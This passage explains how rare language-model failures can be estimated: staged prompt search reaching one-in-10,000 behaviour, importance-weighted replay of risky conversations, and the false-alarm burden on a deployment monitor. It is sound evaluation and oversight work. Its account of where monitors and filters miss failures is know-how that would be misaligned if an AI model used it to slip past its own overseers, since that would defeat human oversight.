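Some methods try to combine a deliberate search for failures with an estimate of their frequency. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. They might find the worst tenth of a set of prompts, then generate similar prompts and find the worst tenth of those. After four such stages, they reach behavior with a probability of 0.1^4, or one in 10,000, without testing tens of thousands of prompts. They used as few as 200 tests to estimate how likely models were to write extremely long responses. However, the probability applies to prompts that a mathematical procedure generates, and the researchers say it doesn't estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

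To estimate the failure rate in real use, a developer could replay risky conversations more often than their share of traffic and correct the result with importance weights, as Williams and colleagues suggest for future versions of their method. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and a quick filter selects 1% of conversations that contain 90% of these failures. A million replays from that 1% would produce about nine failures, compared with 0.1 in a million ordinary replays. Each would count for a hundredth of its normal weight. This method requires a filter that can roughly identify where failures are likely, and the 10% of failures outside its selection would still almost all be missed.

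After release, failures this rare occur in large numbers. A model that receives 2.5 billion messages a day and fails on one in 10 million would fail 250 times a day. But a monitor that caught every failure and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless messages would also raise 25,000 false alarms a day, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.
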